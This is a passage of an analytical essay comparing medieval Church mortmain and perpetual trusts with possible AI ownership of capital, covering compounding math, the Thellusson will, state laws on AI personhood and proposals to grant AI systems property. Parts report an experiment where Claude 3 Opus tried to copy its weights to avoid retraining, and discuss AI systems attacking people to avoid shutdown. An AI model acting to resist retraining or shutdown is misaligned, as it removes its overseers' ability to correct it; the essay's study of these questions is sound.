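Inheritance taxes fall about once a generation, so comparing them with d means converting them to a yearly rate. A family that pays 40 per cent of its wealth every thirty years keeps 60 per cent, and 0.6 is roughly e^(−0.017 × 30). Over the long run, the tax has the same effect as a charge of about 1.7 per cent of wealth every year. (The 1885 duty on corporations took 5 per cent of income, which is only 0.25 per cent of wealth if the wealth earns 5 per cent.)

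An owner that never dies pays no inheritance tax. If the state charged it the yearly equivalent instead, a 2-point gap would fall to about 0.3 points.

| Gap before the tax (d) | Years from 1% to 25%, no tax | Years from 1% to 25%, with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 350 | never |
| 2 points | 175 | about 1,180 |
| 5 points | 70 | 106 |
| 10 points | 35 | 42 |

So an ordinary death tax, converted to a yearly charge, would almost stop a slowly compounding owner from increasing its share but barely delay a fast one. To cancel a 10-point gap, the state would have to take the equivalent of 95 per cent of the owner's property every thirty years.

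A tax exemption can by itself make an undying owner's wealth grow faster than that of families. If families pay tax equivalent to 1.7 per cent of their wealth a year, and the owner has the same returns and spending but pays no tax, its wealth grows 1.7 percentage points a year faster than theirs. This assumes that the government spends the revenue. If it gives the money to other families and they save it, families as a group lose nothing, and the exempt owner's share stays the same.

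Splitting a fortune between two heirs every thirty years similarly shrinks each part as much as a 2.3 per cent yearly charge would, which is more than the tax takes. But the heirs together still own the whole fortune, so an undying owner can overtake every individual family while its share of the country's wealth stays flat.

### Which model fits the Church

The Church's history looks much more like growth by gifts. The Church held about 26.5 per cent of English farmland in 1086. In 1436 the Church and the Crown together held at most 35 per cent of the land. Even if all of that belonged to the Church, the gap d averaged only about 0.11 points a year over those 350 years. A steady gap of one point would have given the Church more than 90 per cent of the land by 1436.

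The two surveys measured slightly different things, but the result does not depend much on the starting figure. If the Church had held only 10 per cent in 1086, the average gap would still have been less than half a percentage point.

The timing of the Church's gains also suggests that they came from gifts, since the monasteries grew fastest while founders were still endowing them. The monks' heavy spending in the 1530s probably left them little to invest.

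Still, the gift model fits only loosely. Donors gave far more in the twelfth century than in the fifteenth, so p was not constant, and no survey measured q. With p at 0.1 per cent and q at 0.2 per cent, a share of 26.5 per cent in 1086 would have become about 31 per cent by 1436. That is within the limit, but many other pairs of rates would also give a share within it.

### Peter Thellusson's will

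Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker who died in 1797, made the most famous English attempt to compound a fortune after its owner's death. A Scottish Law Commission discussion paper on long-term trusts describes the case. After providing for his widow and children, Thellusson left about £600,000 to trustees. They were to add the income to the capital and buy land with it until all nine of his sons and grandsons then alive or in the womb had died. They would then divide the fortune among the eldest male descendants of his three sons.

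The report of the first court case projected a result of more than £19 million if the last of the nine lived another seventy years and the money earned 5 per cent. *Winged Riches*, from The Times, which a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in 1859, cited other calculations that reached £32 million. The estate was worth little more than half a million pounds in 1859, so it had probably shrunk.

Part of the gap arose because the last of the nine died in 1856, which made the trust about eleven years shorter than the forecast assumed. At 5 per cent, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million by then, which is a little over half the forecast but still about twenty times the real figure.

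Contemporaries blamed the lawyers for the fortune's slow growth. The family went to court nine months after Thellusson died, and the litigation lasted about sixty years and produced more than 950 court orders. In 1831 Lord Chancellor Brougham remarked that the Court of Chancery, which supervised the trust, had kept the fortune harmless to the state. He put the capital at less than £500,000 and the annual income at little more than £22,000, up from nearly £20,000 when Thellusson died.

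Legal costs alone cannot explain the result, however. The Scottish Law Commission cites an estimate of £150,000 for all the litigation, while the trust's income over 59 years must have been around £1.2 million even without growth. If the trustees had paid the costs in equal yearly amounts and otherwise earned 5 per cent, the estate would have ended up less than £0.9 million short of the £10.7 million. The Times also blamed the court for letting the Yorkshire estates decay. Land may have returned much less than 5 per cent, but even 3 per cent would have produced about £3.4 million, and most of the missing money remains unexplained.

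In 1800 Parliament limited how long a donor could order trustees to add income to capital, in many cases to twenty-one years after his death. According to the official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, people feared that the wealth concentrated in this way might threaten the power of the Crown. At 5 per cent, money grows 2.8-fold in twenty-one years and about thirtyfold in seventy. But the limit did not apply to trusts set up by corporations, so it left out some of the owners that could wait longest. Parliament dropped it for most new trusts in England and Wales in 2009.

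It is hard to know how much danger the restriction averted. South Africa never had one, and the Scottish Law Commission thought that the country had not suffered as a result. The philosopher Barry Lam is more worried. *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (Lam 2019) describes how Delaware lifted its limit on long trusts in 1995 for everything except land, Alaska followed in 1997, and other states then competed for rich customers by repealing theirs. Lam imagines that if enough rich people ordered their trustees never to give anything up, the dead would eventually control all property. For that to happen, the trusts would have to outgrow everyone else's wealth for centuries, after paying trustees, lawyers and any beneficiaries. Thellusson's trust did not outgrow other wealth even over sixty years, although his family was unusually determined to break it.

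### Who would own capital under full automation

The reinvestment model is also central to a recent argument about AI. In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated economy.

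Trammell and Patel's argument depends on how easily capital, such as machines and buildings, can replace labour. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate more capital, each extra machine earns less and workers become more valuable. This has historically limited capital's share of income, which has fluctuated between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates that supports this view, at least for the United States.

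If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, adding a machine no longer requires adding a worker. Returns stay high as capital accumulates, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital rather than to wages. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) modelled part of this process in *Uneven Growth*, and argued that new technologies increase inequality by raising the incomes of capital owners as well as those of highly skilled workers.

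Automation alone would not make the richest owners' share grow for ever. If everybody faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, d would be zero. Trammell and Patel think inequality would then settle at a very high level. It would keep growing only if some owners saved more or earned more than others for a very long time.

They expect both. The largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel admit that AI could narrow this advantage by making it easier to value such firms or pool small savings.

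Trusts and foundations could gain most from differences in saving. American foundations must generally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel think this rule would matter little if returns were many times higher. Suppose everybody earns 30 per cent, a foundation spends 5 per cent of its wealth each year, and other owners spend 10 per cent. The foundation's wealth would grow five percentage points faster than theirs, and its share of all wealth could rise from 1 per cent to 25 per cent in seventy years. If the others cut their spending to 5 per cent, the foundation's share would stop growing, though its fortune would still increase by about a quarter every year.

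A long-lived owner also has to avoid ruin. Suppose an investment has an even chance each year of gaining 60 per cent or losing 50 per cent. The average return is 5 per cent, but one good year and one bad year turn £100 into £80, so an undying owner that bet everything every year would eventually lose almost all of it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect wealth to concentrate among owners who follow something close to the Kelly rule, a formula that sets the size of each bet to maximise long-run growth. In this example, an owner following the rule would stake a sixth of its fortune each year and keep the rest in cash, and its fortune would typically grow by about 0.4 per cent a year.

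### Whether returns could stay high enough

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would ever take all income. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he calculates the return investors would need to keep adding machines. It must cover the machines' loss of value and reward people for waiting to spend their money. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and savers want another 3 per cent, the return must stay above 33 per cent however much capital there is. If it falls below that, for example because land or energy runs short, accumulation stops. Capital might then receive 70 or 80 per cent of income, and workers the rest.

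This is a good reason to doubt that wages would disappear as a share of income. It is a weaker reason to doubt that one owner could acquire most of the capital. Even if the total amount of capital stopped growing, an owner that saved while others spent could keep buying their capital. Albrecht's limit does reduce the share of national income that such an owner could eventually control.

Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's proposal for a global, progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. He argues that savers would build fewer machines until pre-tax returns rose enough to compensate them, leaving workers with less equipment and lower wages. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend it.

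That argument assumes that owners would rather spend than save when returns fall. An owner instructed to accumulate regardless of the return would keep saving, so it would bear more of the tax. Thellusson's trustees had roughly these instructions.

### If AI systems were the owners

Trammell and Patel assume that people own the capital and that AI systems invest it for them. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi objects that their essay discusses charitable trusts as owners whose holdings grow but leaves out AI systems. He thinks that if the law let AI systems own capital, they would end up with all of it, because they would get the best returns. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay similarly argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would know sooner than people which ones to buy.

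The profits from better investing go to whoever owns the assets, so investing skill alone would not increase AI systems' share of wealth. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good AI advice. If they are right, an AI system investing for itself would earn no more than one investing for a human client, and d would depend on which of them spent less. The prediction that AI systems would own everything holds only if they keep better opportunities for themselves or save more than people do, and if governments go on respecting their property.

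Zvi points out that an inheritance tax raises nothing from owners that do not die, and he expects that in such a future neither AI systems nor very rich people would die. He also notes that AI systems do not consume as people do, so a consumption tax might miss them too. A yearly wealth tax would reduce d directly, if a government could collect it.

AI systems would also have costs, including hardware, which wears out and becomes obsolete much faster than land. If all of a system's wealth were in chips that earned 25 per cent of their value each year but lost 30 per cent, that wealth would shrink by 5 per cent a year, even if the system ran for ever and spent nothing else.

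## What AI systems can own today, and proposals to change it

No AI system legally owns anything, including the chips it runs on. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which have neither. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has settled the question. When a self-driving car crashes, courts look at what the driver and the manufacturer did. If a man leaves his house to a companion robot, the robot cannot inherit it, just as a car could not.

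Software can still make contracts. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts in the United States, validates contracts made by programs but doesn't treat the programs as persons. If a company's purchasing software orders 500 laptops, the company owns the laptops and owes the money. Chesterman thinks that most countries could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now.

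### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho ruled out AI personhood in 2022. At a hearing on an earlier bill that February, Representative Tammy Nichols talked about a tree that owns itself. The final law, *Personhood Status* in the Idaho Code (2023), bars AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" from becoming persons. Companies, towns and other bodies that the state already recognised keep their status.

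Utah followed in May 2024. *Legal personhood restricted* in the Utah Code (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and applies the same rule to plants, weather and astronomical objects. The Code's definitions include corporate personhood, so a Utah court could not treat an AI system as a sort of corporation either. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

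An Ohio bill, *H. B. No. 469*, would go further by barring AI systems from owning or controlling property, including bank accounts and digital assets. It would also void any appointment of an AI system as a company's director, officer or manager. According to Fox News, the sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to keep humans in control of machines.

| | Idaho | Utah | Ohio bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2022 | In force since May 2024 | In committee as of June 2026 |
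| AI as a legal person | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| AI owning property | Barred by implication | Barred by implication | Barred expressly |
| AI managing a company | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Barred |
| Assets an AI system generates or manages | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Attributed to the person responsible for the system |

An Ohio House committee heard *House Bill 469* (2025) three times between 21 October and 13 November 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI spoke for the bill, and TechNet, a technology trade group, spoke against it. In June 2026 the bill's page still listed no vote, and the bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it by the end of the year.

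The rule on assets would be hard to apply. Suppose one company develops a model, another builds a trading agent on it, and a customer runs the agent and makes $10,000. The bill attributes the money to the person responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation", who could be any of the three. Read literally, the bill might also attribute a client's savings to the firm whose software manages them, though Claggett almost certainly doesn't intend that.

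### Wallets, companies and stored weights

The nearest thing to an AI system with its own money is a program that operates a cryptocurrency wallet. Ethereum, for example, is a large blockchain, a shared record of payments that no single bank keeps. In its simplest kind of account, one secret key authorises every payment, and the network does not check whether a person or a program used the key.

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer wallet accounts that can limit an agent's spending or give it a key that expires. One proposed standard supports keys generated inside a sealed part of a chip, where perhaps no human could read them. Another would represent the agent itself as a digital token, so people could buy and sell the agent that controls the wallet.

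Xia and colleagues cite an estimate that blockchain-based agents had a market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. That figure is a valuation of the agents, and the money they control could be far less.

A program does not own money just because it holds the key to it. If a trader gives an agent $5,000 to invest, the money is still hers, and the profits normally are too. If she dies, the money passes to her heirs, though they may not be able to access it without the key. Chesterman mentions scholars who compare AI systems with Roman slaves, who could manage a fund called a *peculium* although it legally belonged to their master.

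A company offers software more independence. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) describes one method, which the law professor Shawn Bayern devised. Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC) with herself as the only member, signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws. That leaves the company with no owner, and the program decides what to do with the property the company owns.

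Bayern's example was a business that runs Bitcoin vending machines. His method depends on a state allowing an LLC to survive without members, and on courts accepting the arrangement. The Idaho and Utah laws do not obviously prevent it, because the company, not the program, is the legal person. Ohio's ban on AI managers probably would prevent it, since it also covers any "similar role".

Developers have also made promises about their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic still owns the weights, and a model could not sue if the company broke its promise. A buyer or creditor that took over Anthropic's assets might not consider itself bound by the promise.

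The promise also covers only storage, and a stored model does nothing until somebody pays to run it. Developers do withdraw models that people still want to use. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, although some users had formed relationships with characters that ran on it (Cheong, 2026, *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*).

### Systems that outlive their owners

A program could keep earning money after its owner died or disappeared. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a newsletter that software compiles from the web, sends to subscribers and charges for automatically. If the ownership record were lost, the newsletter would keep arriving, but the tax authorities would have nobody to bill.

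Fagan, a law professor, worries that such systems would undercut businesses that pay tax. Suppose two tax-filing services each take $1 million in fees and spend $900,000. At the federal rate of 21 per cent on company profits, the one with an owner pays $21,000. The other pays no tax, so it could cut its fees by about 2 per cent and still keep as much money as its rival. Or it could reinvest the whole $100,000 and grow faster than its rival, as any tax-exempt owner could.

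The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates without instructions. Fagan would find an owner for every system:

- If somebody can trace the system to its creator, the creator owns it, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Lawyers call this accession.
- If nobody can trace the creator but the system runs on a server that only one person uses, it belongs to that person.
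- If it runs on a large cloud provider's shared servers, it goes to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes control.
- If taking control costs more than the system is worth, the government or a charity pays a bounty to whoever does it.

The rule for shared servers rewards people for breaking into systems. An owner who had hidden her identity for privacy could lose her business to a hacker who claimed to have found it abandoned. A waiting period and a public notice would reduce this risk, though the system would go untaxed during the wait.

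In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose sometimes holding the AI system itself accountable. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. For example, a legislature could let courts punish an AI system without giving it the vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. When a ship causes damage and its owner is overseas or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it or its cargo to pay the victims. They imagine an AI system that pays its own server costs, outlives its owner and then harms someone. A court could seize the system's operating capital or "arrest" its software. The system would first need a registered identity or some other reliable address.

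Under this proposal, an AI system would hold property partly so that a court could take it away. The amount matters, because a system with $50,000 that causes $2 million in damage can cover only 2.5 per cent of its victims' losses. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman similarly argues that such a person's liability would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing, and he would rather require the people behind AI systems to have money available for potential harms.

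Alexander and colleagues read the maritime cases differently. They think a court that arrests a ship is using it to settle the claims of people it cannot find, not treating it as a person. They also expect that treating something as part person and part object will produce incoherent law, and cite slavery as the worst example. If they are right about ships, courts could seize an ownerless system's money without making the system a person, which weakens one of the main practical reasons for granting it personhood.

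Software is also harder to arrest than a ship because it can be in several places at once. Yampolskiy quotes the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who notes that a program could run three companies in three jurisdictions. Seizing one company's assets would leave the other two unaffected.

### Property as a way to keep the peace

Other writers want AI systems to own property because they think it would make people safer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2024 paper, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider an AI system whose goals conflict with people's. People might switch it off, and it might attack them to prevent that, so each side has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. Both sides could then gain more from trade than from fighting. Trade requires that the system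 can own property, since payment is worthless to a system that cannot keep it.

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the system, a year's trade is worth 10, and it values each year's trade at 95 per cent of the previous year's. Permanent trade is then worth 200, so peace is the better choice. If the system expects people to cancel the arrangement after five years, trade is worth only about 45, and attack looks better. The argument therefore works only if the system believes its property is safe and if it needs something from people. A system that could make its own chips and electricity would value trade at much less than 10 a year.

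Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes much stronger guarantees. Deleting a qualifying AI system would be a crime, and each such system would own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. These property rights would be "unalienable", like a person's right to bodily integrity. Nobody could take the property from the system, but the comparison leaves open whether the system could sell it.

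Sekatskaya, a philosopher, argues that the main reason an AI system would seize power is that people can turn it off. She cites an experiment with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere 35 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when it had no information about new training. This is some evidence that a model may act to avoid retraining. But the researchers had given it the opportunity to escape and did not test whether owning its weights would have made it stay.

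She also considers why a powerful system would keep its side of the bargain once its rights were secure. She argues that there would be many such systems, each with an interest in stopping any other from taking over, and that a war would endanger the power grids and chip supplies they all need. She accepts that this is no guarantee. Rival systems could join forces, and she concedes that an advanced system might eventually automate the physical work it needs people for.

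The cost depends on what a system needs "for its existence". At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a model that takes up two terabytes would cost about $480 a year. Running it continuously on eight chips, rented at $2 an hour each, would cost about $140,000 a year, and running a thousand copies with separate claims would cost about $140 million. The size of the guarantee therefore depends on which systems qualify and how copies are counted, and Sekatskaya leaves both open. Owning particular chips would not be enough, because chips wear out and somebody would have to replace them.

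Her plan also conflicts with the one based on ships. She wants AI systems to pay taxes and be liable for the harm they cause. If a system's only assets are weights and computing power that nobody may seize, its victims and the tax authorities cannot collect anything.

Whether a government could later withdraw the rights depends on which kind of legal person the system becomes. Alexander and colleagues distinguish legal persons that the law creates, such as companies, from those it recognises, such as human beings. A court can dissolve a company, but a state has very little power to revoke a human being's legal identity. They think today's AI systems should remain objects, but they tentatively favour the human kind of personhood for some future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities, because the law would then be more consistent. Sekatskaya's comparison with bodily integrity also points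 to the human kind. If the law granted that kind, a mistake about which systems qualify would be very hard to reverse.

### Wealth without an owner's lifetime

Yampolskiy fears what AI systems could do with property even if they held it only through companies. A company run by software could invest for centuries, and he calculates that $1 million would grow to $1.6 trillion in 150 years at the past century's rate of return. No court could imprison the software. In the United States, the company could also spend money on politics, because the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010 protects political spending by corporations.

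His figure implies a return of about 10 per cent a year, before inflation. With inflation at 3 per cent, the fortune would be worth about $19 billion in today's money. If the economy also grew by 2 per cent a year, the fortune would be about as large relative to the economy as $1 billion is today. The company would also have to avoid taxes, bad investments and lawsuits for 150 years, which Thellusson's trustees failed to do over sixty years.

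One such company would be rich but hardly dominant. The bigger worry is how many there could be, because software can copy itself and, according to LoPucki, some jurisdictions let people form a company in an hour for $70. A thousand companies that followed the same program might act together, and a limit on what each could own would do little to stop them.

Yampolskiy doubted that legislators would prevent any of this. He thought a ban would require changes to company law in too many places, and that clever AI systems would easily evade a limit on wealth. Idaho and Utah have since passed bans on AI personhood, but neither ban changed the company law that Bayern's method relies on.

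Chesterman objects that if an AI system were a legal person, its makers could blame it for the harm it caused and keep the profits. Shareholders and managers ultimately make a company's decisions, but an AI system may act in ways that even its makers cannot explain. Letting the system own property might not make its makers any poorer if they could still decide how it spent the money.

Cheong raises a similar concern about marriage. A spouse usually shares property and can inherit without a will, so a right to marry an AI companion could lead to a right to hold property with one. She opposes such marriages even if the companion is superintelligent and reliable, because the company that supplied it could still change its behaviour or shut it down, and the relationship would end if the customer stopped paying. A widower's estate might then pass to a "spouse" under the company's control. Cheong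 would instead create narrower protections for people who depend on these relationships.

People could also lose influence without AI systems owning anything. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over more of these roles, that need weakens, even if no system rebels or seizes power. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated industry, for example, would have less reason to listen to voters. Ohio's bill would not prevent this, because human shareholders could own all the machines.

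## Where the comparison between Church land and AI-held resources holds

The argument for treating AI systems as lawmakers once treated abbeys has four steps:

1. An owner that never dies escapes the events, such as inheritance, that return property to other people.
2. Its share of all property therefore grows.
3. That growth costs other people income and power.
4. The law should therefore limit what such owners acquire, and should do so early, while their share is small.

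Burgess made most of this argument in a 2011 essay for IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technology. A self-interested AI system with human rights and no fixed lifespan could gather resources indefinitely, and Burgess feared that such beings would become "a permanent overclass". Estate taxes limit family fortunes, and a company's managers keep changing, but neither check would work on an artificial person. Burgess proposed no limit, because every remedy seemed unfair to either humans or machines.

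Yampolskiy (2018), in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?*, adds that nobody would divide an AI system's earnings among descendants. Rothenberg (2016), in *Can Siri 10.0 Buy Your Home?*, quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in a 1789 letter that the earth "belongs always to the living generation". Jefferson was objecting to perpetual constitutions and laws, but Rothenberg applies the remark to AI systems that might keep using up land forever.

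Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, argues that AI systems built on a person's data could give that person far more control over their property and heirs after death than any will could. The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *New Article*, a notice of his work, names AI trustees as the means. Catanzaro expects this to lead to property that nobody can sell and extreme concentrations of wealth. He wants lawmakers to reconsider weakening the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long an owner can tie up property. Long trusts had already raised concern before AI was part of the debate. Waggoner (2010), in *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control*, reports that the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, called the movement for perpetual trusts "ill advised". HIIG's play *Digital Pharaohs* depicts a society that has trained AI systems on its dead and is about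 to vote on freeing itself from them.

An abbey could create both problems, since it never died and often held land on terms that a dead donor had set. An AI system can create one without the other. On Catanzaro's view, a trustee program that follows a dead man's wishes would be harmless if those wishes expired. But a time limit on instructions would not affect an AI system that pursues its own aims, because it isn't following a donor's instructions.

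Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, looks to the fee tail, an old form of ownership that kept land in one family line, for ways to deal with modern trusts that last forever. Neither that paper nor any other work found in a few searches appears to apply mortmain law itself to property that AI systems own, though such work may exist.

### Owners that can go bankrupt

Like an abbey's land, an AI system's property would not pass to heirs. But an AI system needs chips and electricity every hour it runs, and somebody has to pay for them. An abbey did not have to pay anyone to keep existing. After a bad harvest, the monks ate less and still owned the fields.

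*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes AI agents that run on a blockchain and cover their own costs. Such an agent cannot die; "it can only go bankrupt". When its wallet is empty it freezes, and anybody can revive it by adding money, even decades later. The paper's real example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold wallets, issue digital tokens to cover their running costs and create successors. Some of those lines of agents have already died out under market pressure. By the time an agent freezes, its money has gone to its suppliers, so bankruptcy has some of the same effect on property that death had among medieval families.

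A legal guarantee of compute would remove this check. A system with a guaranteed supply would never leave an estate and would never lack the money to keep operating, so the guarantee fits the argument's first step better than ordinary ownership does.

Burgess supports the idea of immortal owners by counting eleven companies more than a thousand years old and nearly 500 that had traded for more than three hundred years. These are a tiny share of all the companies ever founded. The law lets a company last for ever, but competitors and creditors usually put it out of business. AI models have existed for even less time than companies, and Anthropic has already withdrawn Claude 3 Sonnet. Over a hundred people attended a funeral for it, according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026).

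Burgess's remark about managers is stronger. Abbots died, and each death gave a patron or king a chance to influence the house. A company's directors also grow old. A single AI system might direct a company's property with the same aims for a century, and in that respect it would be more of an undying owner than an abbey was. It would be less of one if its developer replaced it every two years with a model with different aims.

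### Gifts, earnings and entitlements

Whether an owner that never dies gains a larger share of property over time depends on where its property comes from. The Church acquired its property mainly through gifts, most of which had stopped by about 1300.

People may give property to AI systems too. Cheong asks whether a thousand AI companions could pool their inheritances and buy an island. She recalls the hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who left $12 million to her dog, which a judge reduced to $2 million. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, thinks the law most likely already permits trusts to maintain an AI companion for ever. Such gifts would matter only if they were common. If property changes hands at death about once in thirty years, and one estate in a hundred goes entirely to AI systems, they would own about 3 per cent of everything after a century, or about 28 per cent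 if one estate in ten did.

Earnings are a more plausible source of growth for an AI system than donations. The Church's growth from gifts stopped when donors lost interest, but an AI system could keep growing by reinvesting what it earns. To gain a larger share of property, it would still have to grow faster than other owners.

A legal entitlement to compute has no close medieval equivalent. A new abbey had no right to land and had to find a founder who would give it some. If the law gave every copy of a qualifying system its own claim to compute, the system could double its entitlement by copying itself. After ten doublings, it would have a claim to more than a thousand times as much, without having earned anything or persuaded anybody. Brakel points out that an AI system could turn into thousands of near-identical versions overnight. Whether the second step of the argument is true could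 therefore depend on how a guarantee is worded.

It also matters whether the law guarantees a fixed amount or a percentage. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and guarantees an AI system 1,000 of them. If the country's stock grows to a million, the system's share falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A guarantee of 1 per cent of the stock would keep its share from shrinking and give it 10,000 chips. No abbey was guaranteed a percentage of the country's land.

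### Land compared with chips

The comparison with Church land fits a data centre's site and electricity connection better than it fits the chips inside. England's supply of land hardly changed, even though people drained marshes and cleared woods, so when an abbey acquired an acre, somebody else had one acre fewer. Sites and large electricity connections are also harder to add quickly than chips. If an AI system buys a thousand chips, other buyers may pay more or wait longer for a while, but manufacturers then have a reason to make more.

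Chips also lose their value, whereas a field that an abbey received in 1180 could still be farmed in 1530. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year, as in the earlier example, a stock of chips is worth about half as much after two years and less than 3 per cent as much after ten. An AI system would have to keep buying chips to maintain the value of its stock.

In one respect, though, compute excludes other people more completely than Church land did. Tenants lived on an abbey's land and kept much of what they grew. When an AI system runs a chip for its own purposes, nobody else benefits from that use. If it sells the work it does on the chip, its customers benefit and other people lose less.

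Rothenberg gives a reason for caution that applies only to land. He argues that owning a home supports a person's self-respect, so he would not let courts give AI systems the same right to own land that people have. That argument is hard to make for computer chips. His other points, that land is scarce and that its owner can exclude everyone else, also apply to compute when it is scarce.

The fear that wealth will buy political power applies to chips as much as to land. Yampolskiy imagines AI-run companies that finance politicians, who then expand the legal rights of companies and AI systems. An owner could then use its present wealth to remove the limits on its future wealth, which is the best reason for acting early.

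Other reasons to act early are weaker for compute than for land. A medieval ban on gifts, if passed after the Church had become rich, left it rich because it kept the land it already had. A ban on buying chips would shrink a large holding within a few years as the old chips became obsolete, so lawmakers could act later if they still had the power to. English history is not a good test of an early limit, because the monasteries grew fastest before any national rule existed. Some towns banned gifts to monks sooner, but their charters don't record the results.

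### Who benefits and who enforces

An abbey's wealth supported its monks and, to a lesser extent, the poor. Some of these people could complain if the abbey mismanaged its property, and so could its patron.

An AI system's property might benefit customers, a charity, shareholders, or nobody except the system itself. Trust law traditionally required every trust to have identifiable beneficiaries. Crawford thinks this rule was meant to ensure that trusts were enforced, since a beneficiary had a legal claim and so a reason to watch the trustees. A trust that keeps an AI companion running may have no such person. Crawford would impose stricter duties and more supervision on such trusts, limit how long they last, and cap what a donor can put into them.

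The 1279 statute relied on lords to enforce it, and they kept the land they seized. A regulator earns the same salary whether or not he discovers an unlawful purchase of chips. The closest modern proposal to the lord's reward is Fagan's bounty for capturing ownerless AI systems, but that bounty is for captures that would otherwise lose money, whereas a lord usually gained far more from a seizure than he spent on it. Medieval lords also lived among the people who could tell them about a gift of land, while an AI system's chips might be in another country.

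Brakel doubts that a fine, or even the threat of being switched off, would deter an AI system as punishment deters a person. This is a problem for rules that rely on fear of punishment. But forfeiture also transferred the land to a mortal tenant or lord, regardless of how the abbot felt. That transfer would still work against an owner that nobody knows how to deter, as long as someone could physically take control of the chips.

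### A ban on selling and a ban on taking

A law dictionary that Catholic Answers quotes calls land in mortmain "inalienable", which in practice meant that its owner could rarely sell it. Sekatskaya uses "unalienable" for compute that nobody may take from an AI system. Property can be subject to either rule without the other.

| | The owner may sell | The owner may not sell |
|---|---|---|
| **Others may take it** | A company's chips, which creditors or the state can seize | Church land, apart from the sales that canon law allowed |
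| **Nobody may take it** | An AI system's guaranteed compute, if it may trade it away | An AI system's guaranteed compute, if it may not |

Only the ban on selling resembles Church land, which kings could and did seize.

An AI system that could sell its protected compute might lose it through a bad bargain, much as a family might lose a farm, so its share could fall even though the state could not tax the compute away. If the system were also barred from selling, any compute it acquired would stay with it until the hardware wore out, or permanently if the guarantee also covered replacements.

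Sekatskaya's comparison with bodily integrity could lead a legislature to ban both taking an AI system's compute and letting the system sell it, since most countries forbid both taking a person's kidney and letting the person sell it. Her argument requires only the ban on taking. AI systems would be no less secure if they could sell spare compute, and other people would have a way to get it back.

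### If losing compute would harm the system

The discussion so far covers AI systems as owners but not what might happen to them. Cheong notes that a sentient companion would have an interest in continuing to exist and in not suffering. Burgess thought that making an artificial person die at a set age would be "tantamount to murder", and that giving it fewer rights than a human would be discrimination. Brakel opposes legal personhood for AI but reports an argument from the Sentience Institute, which studies how societies come to include new beings. The institute argues that legal rights improved the lives of people who had lacked them and would probably do the same for other sentient beings.

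Nobody knows whether any AI system has welfare. If one does, taking away the compute it runs on could seriously harm it. The comparison with an abbey is a poor guide here, because monks could survive the law taking their abbey's manor.

The usual reply is that limiting new acquisitions differs from seizure. The statute of 1279 took nothing that monasteries already held. Similarly, refusing an AI system more chips would leave it with the ones it has, and refusing to fund new copies would take nothing from a system that already exists. A limit also does not have to express contempt for the owner. By 1391 English towns needed a licence to acquire land, even though nobody doubted that townspeople could suffer.

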